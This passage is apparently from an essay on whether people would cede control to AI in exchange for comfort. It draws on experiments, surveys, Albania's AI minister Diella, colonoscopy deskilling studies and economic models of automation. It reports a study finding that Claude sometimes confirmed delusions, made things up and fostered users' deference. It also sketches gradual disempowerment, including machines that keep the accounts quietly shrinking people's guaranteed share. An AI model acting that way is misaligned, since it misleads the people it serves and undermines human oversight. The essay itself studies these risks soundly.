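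People may also be easier to win over with good services than with money. About three quarters of respondents in the 2023 study preferred the democracy when the two societies were otherwise the same. The researchers calculated that incomes would have had to rise by about 400% in Brazil and France, and about 500% in the United States, before a majority preferred the society without elections. In France, however, support for the democracy fell to just over half when only the society without elections had public health insurance, and below half when that society also rewarded effort rather than connections. It took much more to end majority support for the democracy in Brazil and the United States. Competent machine managers might offer these things, but they would have to do better than a democracy that offered them too.

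The price people put on elections doesn't quite measure how much they value control for its own sake. A respondent who imagines a country without elections may picture generals who could jail her. She may want the vote mainly as protection, which she might not think she needed under a kind machine. She could also keep her vote and still lose control, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. Because the survey shows only how she would respond to someone who tried to abolish elections, it can't show whether she would notice her vote deciding less and less.

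### Machines that people can adjust

None of these experiments involved a machine. Psychologists who compared human judgement with that of machines found at first that many people preferred human judgement even when it was worse. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) uses the term "algorithm aversion" for people's failure to use an algorithm that predicts better than humans after learning that it is imperfect. According to the abstract of Dietvorst's earlier doctoral thesis on the causes, which *Overcoming algorithm aversion (by making it protean)* reproduces, people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake.

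This aversion only weakly supports the view that people would refuse machine rule, because someone who rejects a machine for its mistakes might accept one that made fewer.

The 2018 paper has more to do with control. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts and could use either their own or an algorithm's. In one of the studies, slightly under half used the algorithm when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About seven in ten used it when they could adjust its forecasts, even if only by two points on a hundred-point scale. Allowing larger changes hardly raised that share. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more control.

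This finding supports both sides. People did care about having a say, since many of them rejected the same algorithm when they couldn't adjust it. But they settled for a say that changed very little. A company that wanted people to accept machine management could leave them a few settings to adjust, much as Asimov's executives could ignore any single recommendation from the Machines. People could keep a two-point adjustment even after ceding control, because it doesn't let them set aims or change the arrangement.

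*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that such people have a "preference for authorship", which would explain both the control premium and the demand for adjustable algorithms. If people mainly want to feel that a result is partly their own work, they might be content with a small contribution, just as a cook who adds salt to a ready-made soup may feel that she made dinner.

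Other psychologists doubted that people were averse to algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore pointed out that people already relied on algorithms to search the web, suggest dates, choose clothes and manage money. In their experiments, people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They did so even when predicting a song's popularity or whether one person would find another attractive.

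The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than other people did. The two sets of results are therefore easier to reconcile than their names suggest. People often prefer a machine's judgment to another person's, but they are less willing to prefer it to their own. If so, they might not object to machines replacing distant officials as long as they still made their own decisions. Other people already run much of government, so the control premium would do little to keep machines from replacing those officials.

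These experiments tested statistical forecasts, but newer AI systems can carry out a task from a general instruction. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) asked people to report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead set a machine's goal anywhere between accuracy and profit, which gave them some distance from the lie, only 12% to 16% were honest.

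Yet about three quarters of participants said afterwards that they would rather do such tasks themselves in future. Reporting a die roll takes almost no effort, though, so a machine could hardly make it more comfortable. People might be more willing to hand over a laborious task, such as a tax return.

### Attachment to the life one has

Robert Nozick imagined a much more tempting offer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. A person could float in a tank, with electrodes attached to her brain, and have any experiences she liked while believing they were real. She would come out every two years to choose the next two years' experiences. Nozick thought people would refuse, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. He found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about such machines.

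In a survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers (2014), 84% of people refused Nozick's offer of unlimited pleasure in a tank. They would lose more by entering the tank than by letting machines run the economy, which would still leave them real friends and real gardens. But if most people turn down unlimited pleasure, comfort alone may not be enough to persuade them to give up control.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) suspected that people refuse Nozick's offer partly because they are attached to the lives they have. To test this, he asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and then asked whether they would like to leave. If people refuse the offer because they care about reality, they should want to leave. But 46% chose to stay when he told them nothing about their real lives, 50% when he told them that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco,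 and 87% when he told them that they were really in a high-security prison.

These results suggest that some people who refuse the tank show status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whatever arrangement they already have. But the samples were small, and the students may have had better reasons to stay. Someone who leaves the machine loses everyone she has ever loved, even if they were never real. Most of us wouldn't swap our families for richer ones, and her attachment to the people in the machine isn't obviously a mistake either.

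Weijers tried to remove both the familiar starting point and the respondent's personal stake. He described a stranger who, without knowing it, had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and asked which would be better for him from now on. Respondents split almost evenly, so many of the refusals in the original version seem to depend on where people start or on whether they are choosing for themselves. But about half still favoured reality, and someone who thinks people would refuse machine rule can fairly cite them.

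Status quo bias alone doesn't explain why people would accept a change that came in small steps. People attached to their present arrangements should dislike each step a little, and participants in the quiz experiment were most likely to keep control when giving it up would have gained them little. But after each step, people can become attached to the new arrangement. In its first year, the imaginary town might have refused to let software write its budget for good. By the sixth year everyone is used to the software, so status quo bias now works against the councillor who wants to check the budget line by line again.

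Small steps can therefore work like a ratchet, in which people's attachment does little to move them forward but stops them from going back. Those who set the defaults can also use that attachment to move people forward. Under the town's ten-day rule, a councillor who did nothing approved the budget, so even one who disliked change would have helped to pass it.

If this is right, present refusals may not predict future ones. The French and American respondents who valued elections so highly grew up with them. Their grandchildren might grow up under machine administration and value it just as much. Habit could explain why respondents in China put a low value on elections, but Indians have voted in national elections for decades and respondents there did too, so habit can't be the whole reason people value control.

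### A choice with no way back

Participants in these experiments could always take control back. A bet on a partner lasted one quiz question, and a respondent who chose a society without elections still had her vote when she closed the survey. People might choose quite differently if giving up control were permanent.

People might be more cautious about accepting machine rule if it were permanent, but they might also be happier with it afterwards than they expected. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002) let students on a photography course keep one of two prints they had made. Some could swap it later and others couldn't, and those who couldn't swap liked their prints more. But when other students could choose between the two arrangements, most preferred to be able to swap. People offered permanent machine rule might similarly refuse it because it was permanent, yet be content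 with it if someone else accepted on their behalf.

Testing a permanent transfer of control on a whole society would be unethical, but a long-running game could test part of the idea. Groups of players might manage a town's budget for several months with help from a machine. The experimenters would offer some groups complete, irreversible machine management at the start, and offer the others the same thing in twenty steps, each of which made it harder for players to manage alone. If most of the first groups refused but most of the others accepted every step, that would support the Erewhonians' view that the speed of the change matters. Before the last step, the experimenters would also need to ask the second groups whether they knew the steps led to complete machine management. If they knew and continued, the result would look more like consent than drift.

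## What people hand over to AI systems today

Nobody has run such a game, but people already hand decisions to AI systems outside experiments. Their behaviour is better evidence than a novel or a bet on a quiz question, as long as we can tell whether they could take the decisions back.

### What people ask a chatbot to decide

*Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on several four-level scales from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human reader's, which is a lenient standard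 with so few levels.

The researchers count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a plan to clear a forest. If a chatbot convinces her that the forest is scrubland, her belief is false. If she wants to save the forest but is short of time and submits a comment written by a chatbot that doesn't express her view, her action doesn't fit her values.

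This is a much smaller loss than ceding control, since she could write the next comment herself. The definition also leaves out some losses that matter for ceding control. A sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars because he has satellite navigation does not count as disempowered, although he would struggle if the satellites failed.

Conversations rarely show what a user's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor has similar potential influence over a patient, and it does no harm if she gives good advice.

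Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, as were about 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

Krook's studies of legal advice suggested that people keep their most personal decisions away from chatbots. The Claude conversations suggest that people do bring such decisions to chatbots, though people who would never ask a chatbot about their marriage don't appear in them.

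Some users asked Claude what to say to a partner or someone they were dating. Claude gave them the exact words, along with instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending them, and the users came back for the next message. They seem to have sent many of these texts unchanged. Others asked whether a partner was abusive or whether they themselves were in the wrong, and rarely questioned the answer. In most of these cases the user had asked Claude to decide, so it would be misleading to say that Claude took the decision away from them.

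The researchers usually couldn't see what happened after a conversation. They found signs that people had actually acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, mostly from users who came back to complain. One user wrote "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always return to say so.

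In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users rated thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The researchers suggest that this could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", as Dostoevsky's Inquisitor would have expected. But the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated an answer that encouraged them to use their own judgement.

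User ratings fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often because they regretted it, but stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. People can more easily notice that a message didn't sound like them than that they have been wrong about a conspiracy. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that users have kept control of their own decisions.

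In the same feedback data, signs of potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though they never reached 10% of interactions. Users may have been deferring more, or they may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Different people may also have been leaving ratings.

### Whether AI would decide better than politicians

Letting AI choose the words of a text message gives up far less control than letting it run a country. Most of the evidence on whether people would let AI govern comes from surveys, and the answers depend heavily on the question.

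In 2021, IE University in Madrid asked people how they would feel about reducing the number of members in their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Of the Europeans surveyed, 51% were in favour. But the question combined cutting the number of politicians with giving seats to an AI, so someone who simply disliked politicians might have said yes. Under the proposal, human members could also still outvote the AI.

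The Collective Intelligence Project asks people in its international Global Dialogues surveys whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, nearly 38% of the 1,052 participants in the fourth round thought so. In the ninth round, 36.6% did. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* gives a much higher figure, 58%, but it compares AI with "local elected representatives". Either people think much less of local politicians or the two figures aren't comparable. The lower figure is safer to use because two separate rounds produced similar results.

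The ninth round also covered what people wanted AI to do, and far fewer wanted it to make decisions. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports a similar reluctance in a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

| What people considered | Where | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives | Collective Intelligence Project, 69 countries | 36.6% agreed |
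| How they would most like their community's decisions handled | Same survey | 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them, 8.4% a human deciding for them, 49.7% an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide |
| Whether AI should decide the rules everyone lives under, supposing it decides more accurately than humans | Same survey | 65.8% said never |
| Whether AI should have a role in decisions about how to govern the country | Axios, on Pew's survey of Americans | 60% were opposed |

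About ten times as many people thought AI could decide better than politicians as wanted it to decide for them. These views are consistent, because people can believe AI would make better decisions and still want humans to make them. One of the most popular explanations in the ninth round was that humans should make the decision because they are the ones it affects, and at least 45% of every demographic group agreed with it.

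The 3.7% figure probably understates how many people would accept machine rule if they had fewer options. Respondents could choose an AI adviser and still decide for themselves, which sounds better than either kind of ruler. More of them might pick the AI if the only alternative were their current politicians. The two questions also differ in scope, since one is about elected representatives and the other is about community decisions.

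The Collective Intelligence Project recruited its 1,103 participants online, and 67% of them were under 35. It says the survey is not nationally representative. These participants probably use AI more than most people, so it is striking that so few wanted it to decide for them. They were more open to letting AI take part on their behalf: 30.6% would be comfortable having it write their arguments, 26.6% having it represent those arguments, and 9.5% sending it to a meeting in their place. If many residents of a town did all three, AI systems would do much of the talking at its public meetings.

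### Wanting more control

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed a sample weighted to match the US adult population and reported that a majority wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Far more people were concerned than excited about its growing use. Axios put the share who were more concerned than excited at about half, up from 37% in 2021.

If people want more control than they have, they probably don't see the present arrangement as one they agreed to, so some of what looks like acceptance in usage figures may be acquiescence. But respondents can tell a pollster they want more control without giving anything up. Pew's finding therefore doesn't show how much convenience Americans would trade for it, whereas the laboratory experiments at least measured what people would pay for control over a bet. "Control" could also mean very different things to different respondents, from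 switching off AI summaries in search results to having Congress regulate the companies.

Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that some Formula 1 drivers have complained about the 2026 cars because AI now helps determine how the engine deploys its power at critical moments. Like Butler's train driver, they still operate the machine, but they feel that they have less control than they should. A driver can't do much about this alone, because anyone who turned down the new car would have nothing to race in.

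### Albania's AI minister

Albania seemed to go much further than survey respondents had been asked to imagine when Prime Minister Edi Rama added an AI system called Diella to his cabinet in September 2025. Diella had started earlier that year as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain official documents on e-Albania, the government's online portal. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders, making them completely free of corruption. The government gave no details of how humans would oversee it.

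Rama argued for Diella on grounds of impartiality, not comfort. He said that technology has no friends and doesn't fear reprisals, and he described Albania as a country of cousins, where fair dealing is difficult. Sparks and Jayaram similarly argue that an algorithm can free people from the whims of officials. Albanians also stood to gain because the European Union expects the country to fight corruption before it can join. But they didn't vote on Diella. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) says that Rama won the 2025 election by promising EU membership by 2030, and he announced the AI minister four months later.

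*Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that a year after the appointment, the government was still developing Diella's role in tenders. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) quotes an expert who called Diella a standard online service with a human face. So the most famous transfer of political power to a machine had barely taken place. Rama told the United Nations in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

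Albania's government proposed to remove corrupt officials from procurement by using an AI system, Diella, but the people behind it attracted more attention than the system itself. The National Agency for Information Society built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and prosecutors suspect the agency's leaders of rigging tenders for a criminal group. 24-ore's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, says that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development and that no court has convicted anyone. If the charges are true, some of the officials who would run Diella were themselves corrupt. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital government, told the investigators that even the most advanced AI depends on the people who build it, supply its data and check its results.

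The case also shows that people can lose the power to contest a decision even when no machine is involved. A technology entrepreneur said that in August 2025, men in a car with a police siren seized him, put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints about more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Prosecutors suspect that the same criminal group organised the kidnapping. A machine that awarded contracts by published rules might well be an improvement for a businessman in that position, provided he could safely complain about its decisions.

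Rama has since announced a second procurement system, called Gjoni, and promised that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning" (Albeu, *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). If the government keeps this promise and officials can overturn a bad award, Albania will have delegated a task without ceding control of it.

The clearest dispute over consent involves Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice the government used for Diella. She had signed a contract letting the government use her likeness for the assistant on e-Albania, but she says nobody asked her about playing a minister. According to Ta Nea, she is suing for €1 million. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but agreed to hear her case.

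### Whether people can take a task back

People who delegate a task to a machine can take it back only if someone can still do it. The best measurements of this come from medicine, where doctors now use AI to find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. The doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had been in practice for more than 27 years on average.

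Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they had started using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the AI caused the drop, a few months of part-time use were enough to make very experienced doctors worse at finding adenomas on their own.

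There are good reasons to doubt that it did. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out to Science Media Centre España (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no direct evidence of such a loss of skill apart from this study.

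A later trial in Norway was more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across. The experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of procedures at the start and 27.2% at the end, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate was about the same at the end as at the start.

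Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied much on their system, since it didn't improve their results, and so had little to unlearn. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, which makes a small loss of skill hard to detect.

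The Polish doctors had regular days without AI and still seem to have got worse, so the imaginary town's council might not preserve its staff's skills by having them draw up the budget by hand every other year. The Norwegian result suggests that the staff could recover those skills if the council cancelled the software altogether.

Neither study covers a generation that never had the skill, because all these doctors had learned to do colonoscopies without AI before they started using it. Forster's engineers had died before anyone needed them again, and the town's budget officers had retired, so in both cases the people left had no earlier skill to return to. To test that situation, researchers would have to study doctors who trained with AI from their first day, and then switch it off.

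### What people get in return

Butler's Erewhonians expected people to give up control for cheaper food and clothing. Claude's users mostly seem to want reassurance, or the right words for a difficult message. These comforts don't make users richer, and users don't give up any share in government to get them. They can also stop, although that might be hard for a minority. Some told Claude that they couldn't make a decision or get through the day without it.

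In the ninth Global Dialogue, a third of respondents said they would rather have an AI apply existing rules and reach an answer quickly than attend a longer meeting in person. This is closer to Butler's bargain, because they would be giving up a say in a public decision to save time, much as the councillors did when they let the software's budget pass. But people made those rules and could presumably change them, so these respondents would keep the more important power to decide what the rules are.

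They may also have thought they were giving up very little. In the same survey, 48.7% said a main obstacle to having a say was that their view wouldn't change anything. If people hand over decisions because they already feel powerless, better living standards may have little to do with it, and giving them a say that counted might change their minds. About 77% said they would be more likely to get involved if an AI gave them a report explaining what a local decision would mean for their household. Such reports would make them more dependent on AI for information but give them more influence.

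None of these people was offered much higher living standards in exchange for permanent machine rule, so we can't infer from their behaviour whether they would accept. Their behaviour is also weak evidence against drift, because Kulveit and colleagues expect control to slip away mainly through firms and governments, and chatbot records contain little about those. For example, a woman may write all her own messages and still work for a company whose managers no longer understand how it sets her wages.

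## Whether the comfort would last once people are not needed

People who give up control for comfort need the comfort to last, because they could not take control back if it stopped. Butler's Erewhonians expected the comfort to last because machines would need people to build, feed and repair them. If machines could do all this for themselves, whoever ran the economy would need some other reason to keep providing for people.

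### A smaller share of a larger economy

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people keep or increase their wealth but lose their share of economic influence. They live, perhaps very well, on investments, state support or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), while almost all economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In the more extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, people lose even the resources they need to live well, although the economy as a whole looks rich.

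Whether people stay comfortable depends on whether the economy grows faster than their share of it shrinks. Suppose the economy produces 1 unit a year and people consume 60% of it, roughly labour's current share. Machines then raise output to 100 units a year.

| | Output | People's share | What people consume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |
| Relative disempowerment | 100 | 1% | 1.0 |
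| Absolute disempowerment | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

People with 1% of the larger economy consume two-thirds more than before, but with 0.1% they consume a sixth of what they used to. They become worse off once their share drops below 0.6%, and people who held only 1% might have little power to prevent that.

The example slightly overstates the gain, because people also own nearly all the capital today. Counting their income from it, they would start near 1 instead of 0.6, and a final share of 1% would leave them no better off. The example also ignores how income is divided among people. If a tenth of the population received nine-tenths of the final 1.0, everyone else would have 0.1 to share, and most people would be poorer even if the average rose.

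Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, which could make necessities expensive while other things became almost free. They suggest that engaging virtual worlds and pleasant drugs might stay cheap. A family could then have plenty of entertainment but be unable to afford heating.

People might also have to decide before they knew which outcome they would get. In a simplified projection in *Gradual Disempowerment*, inspired by the simulations of economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. Voters who judged the bargain by their pay in the early years would think it was going well.

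### What economic models predict

According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model if automation goes far enough. If machines could do everything people do and outnumbered them, the machines' owners would earn more from them than people earned by working, much as non-Italians together earn more than Italians.

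The models are less clear about the years before that. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), labour's share of output falls if firms can easily replace workers with AI, and rises if they can't. With the paper's baseline figures, AI raises wages but raises output faster, so labour's share falls. But *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) notes that economists still dispute how easily machines replace workers.

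The historical record doesn't settle whether the comfort would last. Kulveit and colleagues treat labour's share of American output as stable, while *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official figures showing a fall from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. It estimates that more automation would lower the share further but still raise average wages. But the fall may have had little to do with machines. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* repeats the economist Matthew Rognlie's caution that much of capital's measured gain went to housing and to firms charging higher mark-ups.

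Higher average consumption would not make everyone better off. In one scenario in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), total consumption is about 18% higher with automation than without it, but low-skilled people with little wealth consume less. They compete with machines for work and own too little to share in the profits.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is more reassuring about workers as a group. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that computers can do all useful work and that computing power keeps growing. A worker then earns at most what it would cost to have a computer do her job. By his higher estimate of the brain's computing power, eight billion people can together do the equivalent of about 8 × 10²⁷ computer operations a second. If the world's computers reached 10³⁰, a billion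 times their present capacity, labour could receive at most about 0.8% of income.

Yet total wages would be no lower than before. Restrepo imagines some workers withdrawing into a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. If wages outside had fallen below the old level, moving workers into the zone would increase total output, but an efficient economy already produces as much as it can. Labour's share shrinks in his model only because everything else grows, so workers as a group never end up in the last row of the table.

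This proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need farmland, and the owner of a data centre might outbid the people there for it. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, partly because AI could help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined income from wages and land would still rise. That would help a farmer who owned her fields but might not help one who rented them.

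### What happened to the horses

Horses are the usual example of workers that people stopped needing. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, inventions such as the canal made horses more productive for centuries, and when railways took some of their work, new tasks appeared elsewhere. Then the internal combustion engine replaced them at nearly everything. As late as 1915, a booklet advertising tractors assured farmers that they would always have to keep some horses.

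Csorba (1959) reported in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* that the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to less than 3.4 million in 1958. For some jobs, a tractor cost up to 50% less per acre to run than mules did. In 1940, slaughterhouses turned about 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms into animal food. Between 1948 and 1958 they took about 40%, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats.

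Cellarius had compared future humans to horses and dogs without distinguishing between the two animals' prospects. By the 1950s Americans no longer needed most of their horses and were feeding horse meat to their dogs. Most Americans didn't need their dogs either, but kept them out of fondness. A population can therefore survive without being useful if those in charge like it enough.

Affection later helped horses as well. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* puts the low point in numbers in the 1970s and describes a slow recovery, to 3.7 million horses, mules and donkeys on farms in 2002. According to Farmer Mac's *Pasture Prime*, people now keep horses for pleasure as well as for work. A riding horse may well live better than a plough horse did, but farms in 2002 had only about a seventh as many horses, mules and donkeys as in 1920.

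Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that people would fare better than horses did when engines replaced them. Engines beat horses by a similar margin at almost every task, whereas AI is much further ahead of people at some tasks than at others, so people could specialise in the tasks where its lead is smaller. People can also use new technology to produce more, which horses couldn't do. And people own the machines and will spend some of the profits on things that other people make. He concedes that his argument would weaken if robots caught up with people at physical work, or if everyone spent their money on status goods that only AI could produce.

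Most of this supports the view that people will still be needed. If Tabarrok is right, they will also keep some bargaining power, and their comfort won't depend on anyone's goodwill. If he is wrong and nobody needs their work, the main difference between people and the horses will be that people can own things. Horses couldn't own a share in the farm, so when tractors made farming cheaper, the savings went to farmers and their customers.

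### States that live on oil

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine (2025) think governments and companies look after people mainly out of need or fear. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they find a precedent in rentier states, which get their oil money whether or not their people can read.

They expect advanced AI to have the same effect on a larger scale. Oil states still need some people to work and fight for them, and they have a reason to plan for when the oil runs out. Neither would be true of a state that got its revenue from AI. In one of their examples, parents might still prefer human teachers, but the government would have no financial reason to fund the schools.

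Real oil states have a more mixed record than this theory suggests. The Intelligence Curse quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person per year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle took the money.

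Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo differ even more, though according to The Intelligence Curse each gets about a third of its state revenue from natural resources. Norway has put its oil money into a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, while about 73.5% of Congolese lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Congo has also been through terrible wars, so resources can't explain all of its poverty. But dependence on resource income clearly doesn't by itself determine how a government treats its people.

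Drago and Laine attribute the exceptions to the power people had over their rulers. Norway was a democracy before it had an oil industry. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats such as Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt.

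If this explanation is right, people who have ceded control can take little reassurance from the good examples. Norwegians could vote their government out, and Omanis could at least make theirs fear a revolt. Drago and Laine also expect that fear to influence governments less once they have AI surveillance and armed drones. They add that an autocrat who grants benefits under pressure can withdraw them once the pressure is gone.

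### Reasons to expect generosity

In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He compared future humans to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and knew the right people but missed out on most of the new wealth. The example is less frightening than he seems to intend, because as far as he understands, the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms. That is much closer to losing relative power than to going hungry. He admits that he has no conclusive argument against people collecting a small rent forever.

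People would most easily get an income by owning the machines. But Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that ownership is very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and in 2022 about 42% owned no shares, even indirectly. Many of the rest have much of their money in their homes, which don't help produce robots or computing power. Someone who owned only a modest house when machines took over all work might have somewhere to live but no income.

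Trammell and Patel think that governments could make up for this by taxing capital. They argue that redistribution would be easier than it is now, as long as democracy lasted, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage them to work. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic debates about AI often rely on unstated assumptions. Two assumptions that matter here are that democracy would last and that the legal owners of machines could still make the machines pay them.

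In discussing democracy, Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep real power without being needed for production, because power can also come from the ability to destroy. AI might let more people do serious damage, and a society could perhaps find a milder form of that threat that would force those in charge to listen. But governments could use surveillance and drones against such threats, and a peace that depended on everyone's capacity for sabotage might not be very comfortable. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and accepts that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

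People's comfort would be safer if the machines wanted people to do well. Banks's Minds look after humans for this reason, not because they need a crew. The machines would need to care about people in particular, though, or at least respect promises made to them. Duvenaud imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land whose energy could support millions of virtual beings, perhaps happier or more admirable than the family. A machine that cared about minds in general might think it selfish to leave the acre to humans.

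Supporting people would also take little of the economy's output. Giving them everything they consumed before would take 0.6% of output when output is 100, and 0.06% when it is 1,000. This makes deliberate cruelty less likely, since nobody would gain much from it. But the United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, and most give less, though they spend far more than that on their own pensioners. How well people fared might therefore depend on whether the machines, or their owners, counted them as fellow citizens or as foreigners.

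The cost of supporting people might not stay small either. Duvenaud expects a long period in which people live comfortably while the machine economy grows around them, followed by one in which land or energy becomes scarce again. People would then be using resources that the machines could use. Providing a family with the same food and housing every year would cost more, because others would offer more for its land.

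### Terms to settle before giving up control

People who wanted this trade could improve their chances of staying comfortable by settling its terms while they could still refuse. Everyone would need an income that grew with the economy, since a fixed sum would buy less and less if machines bid up the price of land and energy. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. Some farmland, housing and energy would also have to be reserved for people, however much others offered to pay.

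People would need protection from their own mistakes as well. Trammell and Patel note that in a fully automated economy, a family that spent its capital could almost never recover, because nobody in it could earn a wage. They mention a limit on how fast people may spend as a possible remedy. Such a limit would make people's comfort more secure but further reduce their control.

Before automation was complete, countries would have to agree on how to tax capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax, so he puts all his new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel estimate that if he earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of his capital as the high-tax one in about a decade. If he earns 100% a year, as he might in an economy where robots build more robots, it takes a year. The low-tax country might soon be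 too rich and well armed for the others to punish.

These terms would be hard to enforce later. People normally enforce a promise by going to court, striking, voting or threatening to revolt, and none of these would work once they had ceded control. Suppose a constitution guaranteed people 1% of everything the economy produced. If machines kept the accounts, they could decide that most of their own activity didn't count as production. If they also staffed the courts, people's share could shrink to 0.1% of actual output without anyone openly breaking the guarantee, and people might not understand the accounts well enough to object.

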